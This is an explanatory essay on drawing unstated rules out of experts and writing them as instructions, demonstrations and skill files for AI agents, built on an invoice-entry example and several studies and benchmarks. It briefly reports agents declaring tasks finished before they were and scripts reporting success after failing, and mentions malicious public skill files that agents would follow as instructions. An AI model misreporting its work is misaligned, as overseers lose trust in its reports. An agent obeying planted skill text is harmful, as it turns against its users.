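Professional methods for collecting unstated rules from experts take time. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists observation, asking experts to think aloud as they work, interviews with probing questions, and reviews of critical incidents. In the critical decision method, as Global Cognition describes it, an interviewer asks experienced people to recount some of their toughest cases and asks how they judged the situation at each critical moment. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* typically involves more than 15 experts and takes three to six months. A report from the US Navy Personnel Research and Development Center called the existing methods labour-intensive and usually not feasible for the Navy's own course designers.

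Six months is too long to spend on an invoice procedure, so the following is a reduced version of the method that one person could carry out in a few days.

Collecting the rules starts with watching the clerk handle real cases that have been chosen deliberately. A random sample of 20 from the month's 200 invoices has only about a 35% chance of including any of the four credit notes. It is better to go through last month's entries first and pick out the unusual ones, meaning those with negative amounts, changed dates or attachments, and any that went to a different queue. The clerk can then handle the next such case while the observer watches, or redo an old one with the papers in front of her.

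At each decision, the observer can ask what would have changed it, for example "What would this invoice have to look like for you to enter a different date?" This asks the expert for a condition, whereas "Why did you do that?" tends to produce a justification or "that's how we do it". Campbell and colleagues' interviews similarly asked for the conditions under which each alternative decision applies. If the clerk answers that she would have entered the invoice's own date if March were still open, the observer has most of rule 1 and can ask how she knows whether a month is closed.

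Next, look for pairs of similar cases that the clerk treated differently. The logic is that of John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases agree in almost every respect and the outcomes differ, the cause probably lies in one of the few remaining differences. Suppose the entries contain these pairs:

| Two similar cases | What the clerk did | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Two documents from one supplier, each for 500, with the same layout | Entered one as 500 and the other as −500 against a January invoice | The other document is a credit note |
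| Invoices dated 30 March and 2 April, both entered on 5 April | Gave the March one a posting date of 1 April and kept the other's own date | March was already closed |
| Invoices for 9,800 and 10,200 | Attached an e-mail only to the larger one | Amounts above 10,000 need approval |

The first pair reveals the credit-note rule. A clerk describing her work from memory says that she enters the supplier, the date and the amount, which is true of both documents. When she sees the two side by side, she has to explain the minus sign, and she points to the words "credit note" at the top of one. The observer can then change one detail at a time, asking what she would do if the credit note covered only part of the January invoice, or if it named no invoice at all. She may know immediately how to handle the partial credit. For the credit note without an invoice number, she may say that she would phone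 the supplier, which shows that rule 3 doesn't cover this case and she has to use her judgment.

The two documents in a pair have to be similar. If they had come from different suppliers, with different amounts and layouts, the clerk could have named any of those differences as the reason. The surgical studies didn't test pair comparison as a separate step, so I recommend it for its logic, without a measured result to support it. Pair comparison also misses any rule that the clerk follows in every case. She takes all supplier names from the register, so no two entries differ in that respect, and the observer has to compare an entry with its letterhead to notice rule 4. A pair of entries also won't reveal the supplier hold if the clerk doesn't know about it.

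Past corrections take the least effort to collect, though they cover only the mistakes that someone noticed. They include reversed entries, invoices sent back from an approval queue, auditors' notes and e-mails that begin "next time, please". Each one records a case in which someone followed the usual steps and got a wrong result, and the message often states the rule. Corrections can also settle which of two habits is right. For example, if the previous clerk entered a dozen credit notes as ordinary invoices and the accountants later reversed them, the reversals show that the clerk's habit was wrong.

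Finally, a second expert should go through the list. Campbell and colleagues sent each surgeon a write-up of their own interview to correct, then merged the corrected versions and sent the result round again. People who agree on the wording of a rule may still apply it differently. Spangher and colleagues cite work by Daniel Ho in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's inspections reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. So it is worth giving both experts the same ten awkward invoices and comparing what they do. If they disagree, the person responsible for the books has to decide.

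If the second expert makes a list before seeing the first expert's, the overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many rules are still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Spangher and colleagues used a related method to estimate the value of criteria they had not found. Say the clerk names rules 1, 2, 4 and 5, and her colleague names rules 2, 3 and 5. Their lists have four and three rules, with two in common, so the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. Together they have named five, which suggests that about one rule is missing. The estimate is crude with numbers this small, and it will usually be too low because two people in the same office tend to remember and forget the same rules.

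### Language models as interviewers

Companies could use a language model to ask these questions at any hour and write up the answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an interviewer of this kind, built to document a company's data tables. It starts with only the name of a table and its columns. It questions an employee, updates its description of the table, scores the result, lists the gaps and decides whether to continue or move on to someone else. If an employee mentions a colleague who may know more, it questions that colleague next. In 864 simulated runs, the interviewer recovered the complete knowledge 94.9% of the time, in some cases without reaching the only specialist.

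The employees were simulated too, each by a language model that held certain facts about the columns. These facts had spread through the simulated company roughly as an infection does. The result is encouraging for finding out who knows what, but we can learn very little from it about the surgeons' problem, because a simulated employee's knowledge is in words from the start and none of it has been forgotten through practice.

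Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, used language models to question 61 professionals in human resources, management, sales and marketing. Each handled a simulated case from their own field, such as a customer who wanted a discount above the salesperson's approval limit, and explained their reasoning in writing. Then GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, played two colleagues who asked what to do and why. The model extracted separate points of knowledge from the responses and assembled them into a preview of an AI agent skill, which participants could correct.

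Participants made few corrections to the model's summaries. Perhaps the summaries were good, or people who can't list their own decisions also don't notice when one is missing from a list. The study examined willingness to share and wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations. A useful test would follow the design of the surgical study. Researchers would compile a reference list of steps from several experts, then compare how many of those steps the model and a trained human interviewer each bring out through questions.

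### What workers are willing to share

Song and colleagues asked half of the participants whether AI systems could reuse their material through an organisation's repository, and the other half whether human professionals could. Among those asked about human professionals, 30 of 31 agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of 30 (76.7%) among those asked about AI systems. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but one more agreement in the AI group would have raised the p-value to 0.053.

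Only some of the reasons for reluctance were about AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them (4.07 against 3.10) and more control over how their knowledge would be interpreted (4.70 against 3.94). Five of them mentioned being replaced, compared with one person in the other group. One participant worried about having "trained AI to replace your functions". Some also doubted that an AI system could handle nuance or emotion. But the most common worry in both groups was that others would apply their knowledge outside the situation it came from.

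Among those in the AI group who agreed to share, 87% released their written reasoning and 65% released their conversations with the simulated colleagues. The pattern was much the same in the group asked about people. Participants described conversations as less controlled than written work and more likely to contain private remarks about employees. Their reluctance to share conversations matters for collecting unstated rules, because the answers to "what would have changed your decision?" come out in conversation. Keeping the extracted rule and deleting the recording might make people more comfortable, though the study didn't test this.

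Participants said they would be more willing to contribute if they could review, correct, restrict or withdraw what they shared, and if they received credit for it. Both conditions mattered more to the AI group, which gave them average ratings of 6.03 and 6.07, where 4 meant no change. Some people preferred to stay anonymous, so contributors shouldn't be named automatically. Both groups also wanted assurances that the material wouldn't be used to replace them or judge their performance. An employer who plans to give the invoices to an agent may not be able to honestly offer that assurance.

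The participants were recruited online for $10, and their jobs didn't depend on the answer. A clerk whose manager wants to record her rules has more at stake and less freedom to say no. She could agree to the interview and leave out how she handles credit notes. Even willing experts leave out a lot, so her manager would find it hard to tell whether she had done so on purpose.

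## Choosing between written instructions and a demonstration

A manager who has collected the invoice rules can give them to the agent as text. She can also have the clerk record herself entering a few invoices, which might make written rules unnecessary. The two methods omit different things. When the surgeons in the last section explained an operation, they left out many actions and most of their decisions. A recording of the operation would show every action but not the reasons for it.

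In programming by demonstration, a person performs a task while software records it to make a reusable procedure. The idea goes back to the 1970s. Few of the resulting systems gained many users, and language models remove only some of the reasons for this.

### From macro recorders to spoken explanations

*Eager*, Cypher's chapter in the 1993 collection *Watch What I Do*, illustrates the limits of macro recorders. A user selects "William" in the line "Dear William", then "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid". Anyone watching can see that the user wants everything after "Dear", but a macro recorder can't infer that rule and apply it to "Dear Ms. Atkins". In *Your Wish is My Command*, Lieberman (2001) calls generalisation, the step from recorded cases to a rule, the central problem of the field.

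Cypher's program, Eager, ran in the background on a Macintosh and looked for repetition, such as a user copying the subject lines of messages into a numbered list. Eager compared each new action with the earlier ones. When it found two actions of the same type whose objects formed a pattern, such as text copied from card 2 and then from card 3, it treated the actions between them as one round of a loop. If the next actions also fitted the pattern, an icon appeared and Eager highlighted the next item in the pattern in green. The user could carry on by hand, check that the green items were right, and then click the icon to have Eager finish the job.

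Seven people tried Eager without any explanation. They did 17 of their 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17. But Cypher reports that all seven were uncomfortable giving up control, and three clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, without checking anything. Eager also couldn't handle conditions. If an action broke the pattern, the program treated the task as non-repetitive, although the user might have reached an exception. A credit note among the first few invoices would probably have stopped it from finding the pattern.

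CoScripter, developed at IBM's Almaden research centre, recorded work in a web browser as readable text, such as "click the Search button", which users could edit and share on a company wiki. For *CoScripter*, Leshed, Haber and colleagues interviewed 18 employees about how they learned procedures, and 13 mentioned trial and error. One described paying a bill through the purchasing system, where "it's the same values every month". After more than ten months, over 50 employees were using CoScripter regularly and by choice, though that is a small number for a large corporation.

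SUGILITE, an assistant for Android phones, added spoken instructions to demonstrations. In *Demonstration + Natural Language*, Li, Mitchell and Myers (2021) argue that a recording often captures what the user did but not why, while spoken instructions are flexible but ambiguous, so they used each to clarify the other. For example, if a user asks for a cappuccino and then taps that drink in a list in the Starbucks app, SUGILITE can match the word with the tap, infer that the drink may vary, and take the alternatives from the rest of the list.

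### Which of the old failures remain

Lieberman thought the main obstacle to programming by demonstration (PBD) was the programming community's conservatism. Lau (2008), in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, blamed poor usability. She had worked on three of these systems, including CoScripter, and had user complaints to support her view.

Language models ease several of the problems she describes. SMARTedit, a text editor that learned from examples, displayed steps such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold". Users wanted descriptions like "delete all hyperlinks", and a language model can write those. Sheepdog, which learned Windows administration from experts' recordings, could be corrected only with another recording, whereas people can now correct an agent by editing a sentence. Early versions also failed if an instant message popped up, but an agent that reads the screen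 has a fair chance of handling that. Users rarely provide more than a handful of examples, but a model that already knows a good deal about office work can make a plausible guess from one.

Undetected failure is still a problem. CoScripter sometimes went wrong halfway through a script and then reported success, and few users watched closely enough to notice. Agents on *MYPCBENCH*'s simulated desktop also often declared a task finished before it was.

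Rare but serious errors also remain a risk. Administrators worried that a Sheepdog procedure might wipe a client's hard disk. As Lau points out, 99% accuracy isn't good enough if the other 1% can be destructive. In the invoice job, 1% is two invoices a month, and either could put a supplier on hold.

Teaching also takes time. SMARTedit's users felt they could make a quick edit faster by hand, and some CoScripter users took longer to find the right script than to do the task. Better models don't save much time on a task that comes up only once, because anyone who demonstrates it has already done it.

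### Why one recording does not fix a rule

On 1 April, the clerk records herself entering an invoice dated 28 March and types 1 April as its posting date. She is applying rule 1, because March is closed. But the recording also fits several other rules. On 9 April, she records a second invoice, dated 3 April, and gives it a posting date of 3 April. The table shows the date each candidate rule would produce.

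| Candidate rule for the posting date | First recording | Second recording |
|---|---|---|
| *What the clerk typed* | *1 April* | *3 April* |
| Use today's date | 1 April | 9 April |
| Use the first of this month | 1 April | 1 April |
| Always use 1 April | 1 April | 1 April |
| Use the first open day if the invoice's month is closed, otherwise the invoice's own date | 1 April | 3 April |
| Use 1 April for invoices dated before 1 April, otherwise the invoice's own date | 1 April | 3 April |
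| Use the first of this month for invoices from an earlier month, otherwise the invoice's own date | 1 April | 3 April |

All six candidate rules fit the first recording. The second recording eliminates three of them, leaving the correct rule and two incorrect ones, a fixed cut-off date and a rule about earlier months.

SMARTedit's learning method worked in the same way, by keeping every hypothesis that fitted the examples so far. Computer scientists call this set a version space:

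V = {h ∈ H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every recording i}

H is the set of rules the system can express, xᵢ is the situation in recording i, and yᵢ is what the user did. Each new recording can remove rules from V but never add any. If the clerk had mistyped the second date as 4 April, no candidate in the table would have fitted both recordings. When no candidate fitted, SMARTedit stopped making predictions, and the user had to start again.

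More recordings would help only if they contained the right cases. An April invoice entered in May, after the accountants have closed April, would rule out the fixed cut-off, because the clerk would give it a posting date of 1 May while the cut-off rule would keep the April date. To rule out the last rival rule, she would need an invoice from an earlier month that is still open. If the accountants always close a month on its last day, she will never have one to record. The two rules will then give the same results until the accountants close a month late, when an agent following the wrong rule will start posting invoices to the wrong month.

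The clerk could settle all this by saying, as she types the date, "March is closed, so this goes on the first day of the open month." That gives both the condition and the replacement date. The recording is still useful because it shows which date field she means and, if she looks them up, where the software lists the closed months.

Exact limits have the same problem. From recordings of the earlier pair of invoices, for 9,800 and 10,200, an agent could tell only that the limit lies between the two amounts. The clerk would have to record many more invoices to narrow it down, when she could just write "above 10,000". A recording also doesn't show what she avoided. If she doesn't save an invoice because that would put the supplier on hold, the recording shows nothing at that point.

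A language model can treat some candidate rules as more likely than others. Given only the first recording, it might well choose the closed-month rule, because closing the books is common practice. General knowledge of bookkeeping is little help with local conventions, though. If the clerk sends one invoice without a purchase order number to the department head's queue, the reason could be the missing number, the supplier or the amount. The agent may pick the wrong reason and apply it for months without anyone knowing it made a choice.

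### What a recording adds to a vague request

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested whether demonstrations help a language model and whether their layout matters, using 85 tasks in Google Slides. For 43 tasks the description was vague, such as "make this slide look more professional". The other 42 had precise descriptions and served as a control.

The experiment had five conditions. In one, the model received only the task description. In the other four, it also received a recorded sequence of actions for the task, with the same actions laid out differently in each. For example, the flat version of a task to make a title bold and set its size to 36 points listed seven steps, from clicking the title to pressing Enter. The grouped version put the same steps under three headings: select the title, apply bold, and set the font size. The other two versions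 added labels or notes to these layouts.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, attempted each task three times in each condition, for 1,275 runs in total. A program checked the finished presentation, and a task counted as passed if at least two of its three runs succeeded.

| What the model received | Vague tasks passed, out of 43 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 33 | 76.7% |
| Flat list of steps | 37 | 86.0% |
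| Flat list with a type label on each step | 37 | 86.0% |
| Grouped steps with a type label on each group | 39 | 90.7% |
| Grouped steps with type labels, conditions before and after each group, and marked parameters | 39 | 90.7% |

On the precise tasks, the pass rate was between 85.7% and 88.1% in every condition, so demonstrations didn't help overall. Three of these tasks needed a demonstration, but two others passed without one and failed with all four versions of the demonstration, because the recording contained colours or coordinates that didn't match the task.

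The evidence that demonstrations help on vague tasks is reasonably convincing. With the fullest version, six tasks changed from fail to pass and none from pass to fail. If demonstrations made no difference, each of the six would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of all six changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

The evidence for grouping is much weaker. The model also passed the same six tasks with the flat list. The flat list did worse only because the model failed two tasks that it had passed without any demonstration. In one of them, making the title and subtitle consistent, the list mixed steps for the title with steps for the subtitle, and Xing and colleagues report that the model confused them. Across all 85 tasks, the simpler grouped version and the flat list gave different results on only four, and the grouped version did better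 on three of those. If each version were equally likely to do better on each of the four tasks, a split at least that uneven would occur more than 60% of the time.

The paper's main example doesn't support grouping either. The task is to add contact information to a slide, which requires opening the text-box tool through a four-keystroke menu search. Xing and colleagues write that the model sometimes got these keystrokes wrong when working from the flat list, but in their results it passed all three runs with that list. Putting headings over groups of steps takes almost no effort, so it is still sensible advice.

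The experiment has some larger limits as a guide to the invoice job. The model wrote a plan of calls to Google's programming interface, which software then executed, so the gains may differ for agents that work through the screen, which other studies have measured. The checks were also lenient on the vague tasks. When a task asked for a consistent title and subtitle, any matching size and weight would pass, whichever the user preferred. A demonstration could therefore help the model find a procedure that worked, but the experiment didn't test whether the model followed an unstated rule. No condition gave the model the missing procedure as ordinary written instructions, so the results can't show whether a recorded demonstration works better than written instructions.

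### Demonstrating, prompting and building by hand

A small user study in *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison more directly. The paper describes a browser extension that records a user's clicks and typing and turns them into a diagram of subtasks. A separate agent carries out each subtask, following a written prompt that the user can edit. Toby Li worked on both this project and the earlier SUGILITE.

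Twelve people aged 20 to 24 each did three tasks, using a different method for each. They demonstrated one task, wrote a single prompt for another, and built the diagram by hand for the remaining one, without recording anything. The table shows how many were satisfied with the result of their first attempt.

| Task | Demonstration | Single prompt | Diagram built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting about a trip on two social networks (easy) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
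| Planning a weekend trip (medium) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Collecting news about US visa rules (hard) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Li and colleagues conclude that demonstration has advantages on more complex tasks. Participants' ratings support this conclusion. On the two harder tasks, they rated their overall experience 6.13 out of 7 with demonstration and 4.00 with prompting, and they found demonstration less demanding. The completion figures do not support it. Demonstration had more successes overall only because of the easy task, while on the two harder tasks prompting succeeded in six of eight attempts and demonstration in five. With only four people for each combination of method and task, neither pattern is reliable. Participants also judged the results themselves, so a method that felt better may have seemed to work better.

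The hand-built diagrams had the highest total, although the paper's abstract presents demonstration as the best of the three. Participants built each diagram by writing instructions one subtask at a time, and they liked having the work divided up. Dividing a task into parts may therefore help as much as recording it, but the difference between 10 and 7 people out of 12 could easily be due to chance.

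Participants' comments on the methods may be more useful than the scores. One complained that with prompting, "You have to tell it exactly what to do." Another started with only a rough idea of the procedure and worked it out while demonstrating. Participants also went back to text when something went wrong. For example, when an agent picked up the wrong departure details for a trip, the user corrected that subtask's prompt. Only two of the 12 noticed that the diagram was changing while they worked, so users may miss a wrong guess even when it is shown on the screen.

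ALLOY's recorded workflows don't support conditions or loops, the same gap Eager had three decades earlier. Five of the six invoice rules apply only in certain cases. A user could perhaps add "if the invoice's month is closed" to the prompt for the subtask that enters the date, but that would be a written instruction rather than a demonstration.

### Matching the method to the task

Most office jobs need both written instructions and a demonstration. For the invoices, it makes sense to start with the six rules in writing and add a recording of the clerk entering one ordinary invoice and one credit note, explaining her choices as she goes. The text then covers the conditions, and the recording shows the agent where things are in the payables system.

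The table below applies the same reasoning to other tasks. Xing and colleagues' results support the row on precise instructions and, less directly, the row on hard-to-find controls. The other rows rest mainly on the arguments above.

| Feature of the task | What it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is already precise and the agent knows the software | Text | "Set the title to 36 points" |
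| The right action depends on a condition | Text | A posting date that depends on whether the month is closed |
| The rule has an exact limit | Text | Approval for amounts above 10,000 |
| The agent must avoid something, or the effect appears later | Text | An invoice that would put a supplier on hold |
| An exception is too rare to come up during recording | Text | A credit note that names no invoice |
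| The job comes up only once | Text | A single unusual refund |
| A control or shortcut is hard to find or describe | Demonstration | A tool that opens only through a menu search |
| The expert does the steps by habit and can't list them | Demonstration, with questions afterwards | The order in which the clerk opens the screens |
| The user has only a rough idea of the procedure | Demonstration, then edits to the text | Planning a trip |
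| The steps are visible but the reason for a choice isn't | Both | A credit note entered as −500 against a January invoice |
| The job repeats with different values each time | Both | 200 invoices a month |

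## Writing the rules down as instructions and procedures

The clerk's six rules fit on half a page. A new employee given only these rules would soon ask which documents in the folder count as invoices, what to do when there is no approval e-mail, and who deals with a document that fits none of the rules. An agent that works through the folder overnight may have nobody to ask, so whoever writes the instructions has to answer these questions in advance or tell the agent to set aside the documents that raise them.

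### The parts of a specification

People who design procedures for agents list similar parts. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) separates the fields on when a procedure applies from those on the work itself. The first group covers when to use the procedure, when not to, and what must be in place first. The second covers the steps, the decisions, what the agent should see after each step, and when to stop. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) adds what the organisation permits, which procedure comes next, and small scripts that check the result. Eight parts are enough for the invoices.

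| Part | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Invoices and credit notes in this month's folder, but no reminders, statements or quotations |
| Inputs | The folder, the supplier register, the list of closed months, the department head's mailbox |
| Steps in order | Open the document, find the supplier, look for exceptions, fill in the form, check it, save |
| Conditions for exceptions | The six rules |
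| Fields that must not change | Suppliers' bank details and payment terms |
| Checks | The supplier is not on hold after the save; at the end, entries and referred documents add up to the number of files |
| When to stop | A supplier goes on hold, or the same error message appears twice |
| Who decides open cases | The clerk for missing papers, the accountants for dates and credit notes |

The fifth part is easy to forget, because no employee would think of changing those fields. An agent that notices a new account number on an invoice might copy it into the register, which is what someone sending forged invoices wants. Written instructions often omit restrictions. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, in which only 14.5% specified security or governance constraints.

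A written step can also be too vague to follow. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a patient registration procedure from a Texas clinic that tells staff to verify the patient's insurance in step 4 and again in step 6. It doesn't explain how to do so or why they need to do it twice, though the staff presumably know. When the researchers had a language model write procedures of this kind, an early draft told the reader to calculate a smoking risk index "using preferred methodology". Once the model also had the list of data fields, it named the three allowed values (never, former and current). The instruction "Use the correct posting date" is vague in the same way as the early draft, because it doesn't explain how to determine the correct date.

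### Prompts, procedures, tables and skill files

The simplest way to give an agent a specification is to paste it into a long prompt. The agent then has all of it from the start, but the text shares limited space with everything else the model has to process. According to Anthropic, each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the word fragments used to measure text), and a model with room for 200,000 can fill up in well under 100 screenshots. Two hundred invoices require far more screenshots than that, so the program around the model has to discard or summarise old material along the way. If a summary shortens rule 5 to "attach approvals", it omits the limit of 10,000. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep the user's instructions word for word in every summary, along with the decision criteria, the exceptions found so far and a list of the items done.

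Long-standing instruction files have had mixed results in programming. Bakal reports that Liu and colleagues found such files cut an agent's running time by 28%, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that they lowered the success rate and raised costs by over 20%. Neither study had been peer-reviewed.

A company may already have a standard operating procedure (SOP), a written step-by-step description of the job. Staff and the agent can then both work from it, and the accountants have only one document to keep current. Its usual weakness, as with the clinic's procedure, is that it was written for readers who already knew the job.

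A skill file solves part of the space problem. It is a text file named SKILL.md, in a folder that may also hold scripts and examples. The agent at first sees only the file's name and a short description, and reads the rest if the description fits the task. An agent asked to enter invoices might never open a file described as "Payables procedure, version 3", whereas "Use when entering supplier invoices or credit notes" would match the request. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in October 2026. OpenAI Codex also loads such files. Companies should read a skill file from the internet before using it, because an agent follows its contents as instructions. Chalef and colleagues cite a survey of 98,380 public skills that found 157 malicious ones.

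| Form | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | A job that comes up once, with few rules | Takes up space throughout the run |
| SOP | A job that staff and agents share | Often omits what staff already know |
| Decision table | Several conditions that can occur together | Doesn't show where things are on the screen |
| Skill file | A recurring job, one of many that the agent does | The agent may not open it, or may read it and ignore it |

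These forms combine well. For the invoices, a skill file could contain the steps in order, with a decision table for the exceptions.

### The six rules as a decision table

A decision table lists each condition with its resulting action. This one puts the rules in the order an agent could apply them.

| Rule | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (Every document) | Take the supplier's name from the supplier register | |
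| 2 | Is the purchase order number missing? | Send the document to the department head's queue and go to the next one | Continue |
| 3 | Is it a credit note? | Enter the amount as negative, against the original invoice | Enter the amount as positive |
| 1 | Is its date in a closed month? | Use the first day of the open month as posting date | Use the document's own date |
| 5 | Is the amount above 10,000? | Attach the approval e-mail | Attach nothing |
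| 6 | Would saving it take the supplier over its limit? | Don't save it; refer it to the accountants | Save |

Whoever fills in the table has to make some decisions. Rule 6 was only a fact about the software, so somebody had to decide what the agent should do about it, and the check has to come before the save. Somebody also had to fill in the "no" column with answers that weren't in the list of rules.

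The table still has two kinds of error. One is a conflict between rules, which appears only when two conditions are true of the same document. Five yes-or-no questions allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but eight of them are impossible because a credit note reduces what the company owes and so can't take a supplier over its limit. Going through the questions two at a time takes only a few minutes and is less tedious than writing out the other 24 combinations.

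Suppose a credit note dated 28 March refers to a January invoice and arrives in April, when January and March are both closed. Rule 1 would give it a posting date of 1 April, although the clerk stated that rule only for invoices. Rule 3 puts it against the January invoice, and an agent could take this to mean January's books, so that the charge and the refund cancel out in the same month. Under the table, the credit note gets the April date because the question about closed months applies to every document, but nobody noticed that this was a choice. The accountants may well agree with the result, but they should be the ones to decide.

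| Document | Problem | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit note from a closed month | Rule 1 leads to 1 April, while rule 3 could mean January | Post it on 1 April and link it to the January invoice |
| Credit note without a purchase order number | Rule 2 sends it to the department head, while rule 3 has the agent enter it | Enter it if it names an invoice |
| Credit note for 12,000 | The agent enters −12,000, which is not above 10,000, and attaches no approval | Ignore the minus sign when checking the limit |

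The sequence of the rows hides the second problem. The question about order numbers comes first, so the agent sends the credit note away before reaching rule 3.

The other kind of error is a missing rule. The table has no rule for a credit note that names no invoice, a supplier missing from the register or an approval e-mail that doesn't exist. In these cases the agent at least reaches a step it can't complete. A duplicate of an invoice already entered is more dangerous. If the invoice is an ordinary one, the answer to all five questions is "no", so the agent saves it and the company may pay twice.

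Defining the ordinary case and referring everything else to a person is safer than adding a last row for "anything unusual", which wouldn't help much because the duplicate looks normal. The instruction could read: "Save only if the supplier is in the register, the invoice number is new for that supplier, and the invoice is in our own currency." A case that nobody thought of is then more likely to go to a person, but the agent will refer more cases overall, at least at the beginning.

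### How well agents follow written procedures

A good specification is useful only if the agent follows it. The June 2025 version of *SOP-Bench* had 1,811 tasks in ten fields, including patient intake, dangerous goods and e-mails from online sellers. The procedures resemble company documents, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted them and people who knew each field corrected them. The researchers began with a clear version of each procedure, then made some messier by adding background, tangential advice, outdated alternatives and unnecessary tools that resembled the right ones. Each task came with a test case that people had checked.

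The researchers tested two agent designs. One chose from a list of programmed functions and succeeded in 27% of tasks on average. The other alternated written reasoning with actions and succeeded in 48%. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the type of failure may have persisted. When an agent had many more tools than the task required, it nearly always chose a wrong one. A payables system with three similar date fields could cause the same trouble, and so could a procedure that still describes last year's approval process. It is better to delete the old text than to rely on the agent to ignore it.

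*SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoids clutter by never showing the agent the whole procedure. It turns the procedure into a graph in which each point is an action and each connection has a condition, such as "if the month is closed". After every action, a program shows the agent only the steps that can come next and the tools for those steps. An agent entering an invoice this way couldn't save it before reaching the step for saving.

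Ye and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 134 household tasks in a text-based game, such as cooling an object and putting it away. With the procedure and some worked examples, the agent completed 119 tasks. A comparable agent with the examples but no procedure completed 113. Some failures came from disregarding the procedure. For example, when the task was to examine an object under a desk lamp, the agent tended to pick up the lamp, although the procedure was to pick up the object. On a customer-service test, the system reached 99.8% accuracy after the researchers improved the procedure's wording, a step they call SOP engineering. They built that test themselves, so a company shouldn't expect the same accuracy with its own procedures.

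*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment on skill files. It tested seven combinations of a model and its maker's command-line tool on 84 tasks, using programs to check the results. Each combination attempted every task five times without skill files and five times with files that reviewers had checked. In the February 2026 version, the average pass rate rose from 24.3% to 40.6% with skill files, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. (A caption in the paper gives 12.66 points, but the results for the seven combinations support the higher figure.) The pass rate on office tasks rose from 24.7% to 42.5%. Gains were smallest in software engineering, at 4.5 points, probably because models' training already covers that work well.

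Skill files made the results worse on 16 of the 84 tasks. When five of the combinations had to write their own procedure before starting, their pass rate fell by 1.3 points on average. They had no new information to add. An agent asked to write the invoice procedure would have the same problem, because nobody has told it about the 10,000 limit. Skill files that software compiles from records of successful runs may still help. Chalef and colleagues, whose company sells such a service, report gains of 4.5 to 18.8 points when weaker models repeated the same tasks.

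*SkillsBench* is also a source for the advice to keep skill files short, but its evidence for this is weak. Scores rose by 18.8 points with moderately detailed files and fell by 2.9 with exhaustive ones. The exhaustive group contains only 140 runs, or about four tasks, since each task was attempted five times with each of seven combinations. One task in the benchmark lost 39.3 points with its skill files, and a task like that would lower a four-task average by almost ten points. The comparison is also between different tasks, not between short and long files for the same task. Short files are easier to keep current, which is reason enough to prefer them, but saving three lines doesn't justify leaving out the credit-note rule.

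The gain of 16.2 points doesn't transfer directly to the invoices either. The tasks ran in a text terminal without a graphical interface. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, asks for independent replication on other benchmarks. More importantly, the task writers made sure that a knowledgeable person could solve each task without the skill file. The files therefore supplied know-how, while the invoice specification has to supply facts that even a skilled person couldn't work out.

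### Recording where a rule stops working

A decision table gives the conditions for an action but not the experience behind them. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a format that records both. They argue that companies record what to do in the normal case but not the incidents in which it went wrong, although experienced employees rely on those incidents. The format, O-I-B-A-R, has five stages: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. Here is rule 3 in this format, with an invented incident.

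| Stage | Entry for rule 3 |
|---|---|
| OPEN: a judgment that could be wrong, and where it applies | For this company's suppliers, a credit note goes against the original invoice |
| IS: when it holds | The credit note takes back a charge on one invoice |
| BUT: a real case in which it failed | A supplier sent its yearly volume discount as a credit note; the clerk set it against the latest invoice, and the department was charged too little for that order |
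| ACTION: what to do now | Find out what the credit refers to, then enter it or refer it to the accountants |
| RESULT: what happened | The accountants spread the discount over the year's orders, so the rule needs a separate line for discounts |

The entry under BUT must be a concrete incident. "The credit note doesn't take back a charge on one invoice" adds nothing because it only negates the IS entry. The writer then looks for the one thing that differed between the successful case and the failure, as in the earlier comparison of similar invoices. If several things differed, the incident needs to be split up. Here, the difference is what the credit refers to.

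That difference becomes a question to answer for every later credit note. Li and Zhao call the question a suspension until it is answered. If the answer is in a database, the agent looks it up. Otherwise, a named person supplies it. This is more precise than "refer complex cases to a human". In their customer-service example, the agent hands the case to a person when it can't tell whether an upset customer wants sympathy or a refund amount.

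The format also separates known exceptions from documents with unreadable information, which an ordinary rule does not. A yearly discount is a known exception to rule 3. A badly scanned credit note with an illegible invoice number might fit the rule once someone has read the number. An agent that knows only the normal case would find that neither document fits, though the discount needs a different entry and the credit note needs a phone call.

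Li and Zhao neither have nor claim evidence that any of this improves an agent's work. They supply a short program that checks only whether the notation can distinguish these situations. They also list hypotheses to test, including that rules with a recorded failure and an open question will lead to fewer wrong actions in borderline cases. The format would lose its appeal if two analysts drew different conclusions from the same incident, or if a fixed checklist worked just as well. It still seems worth trying on the two or three rules that cause the most trouble, since it takes little more effort than writing down the last mistake.

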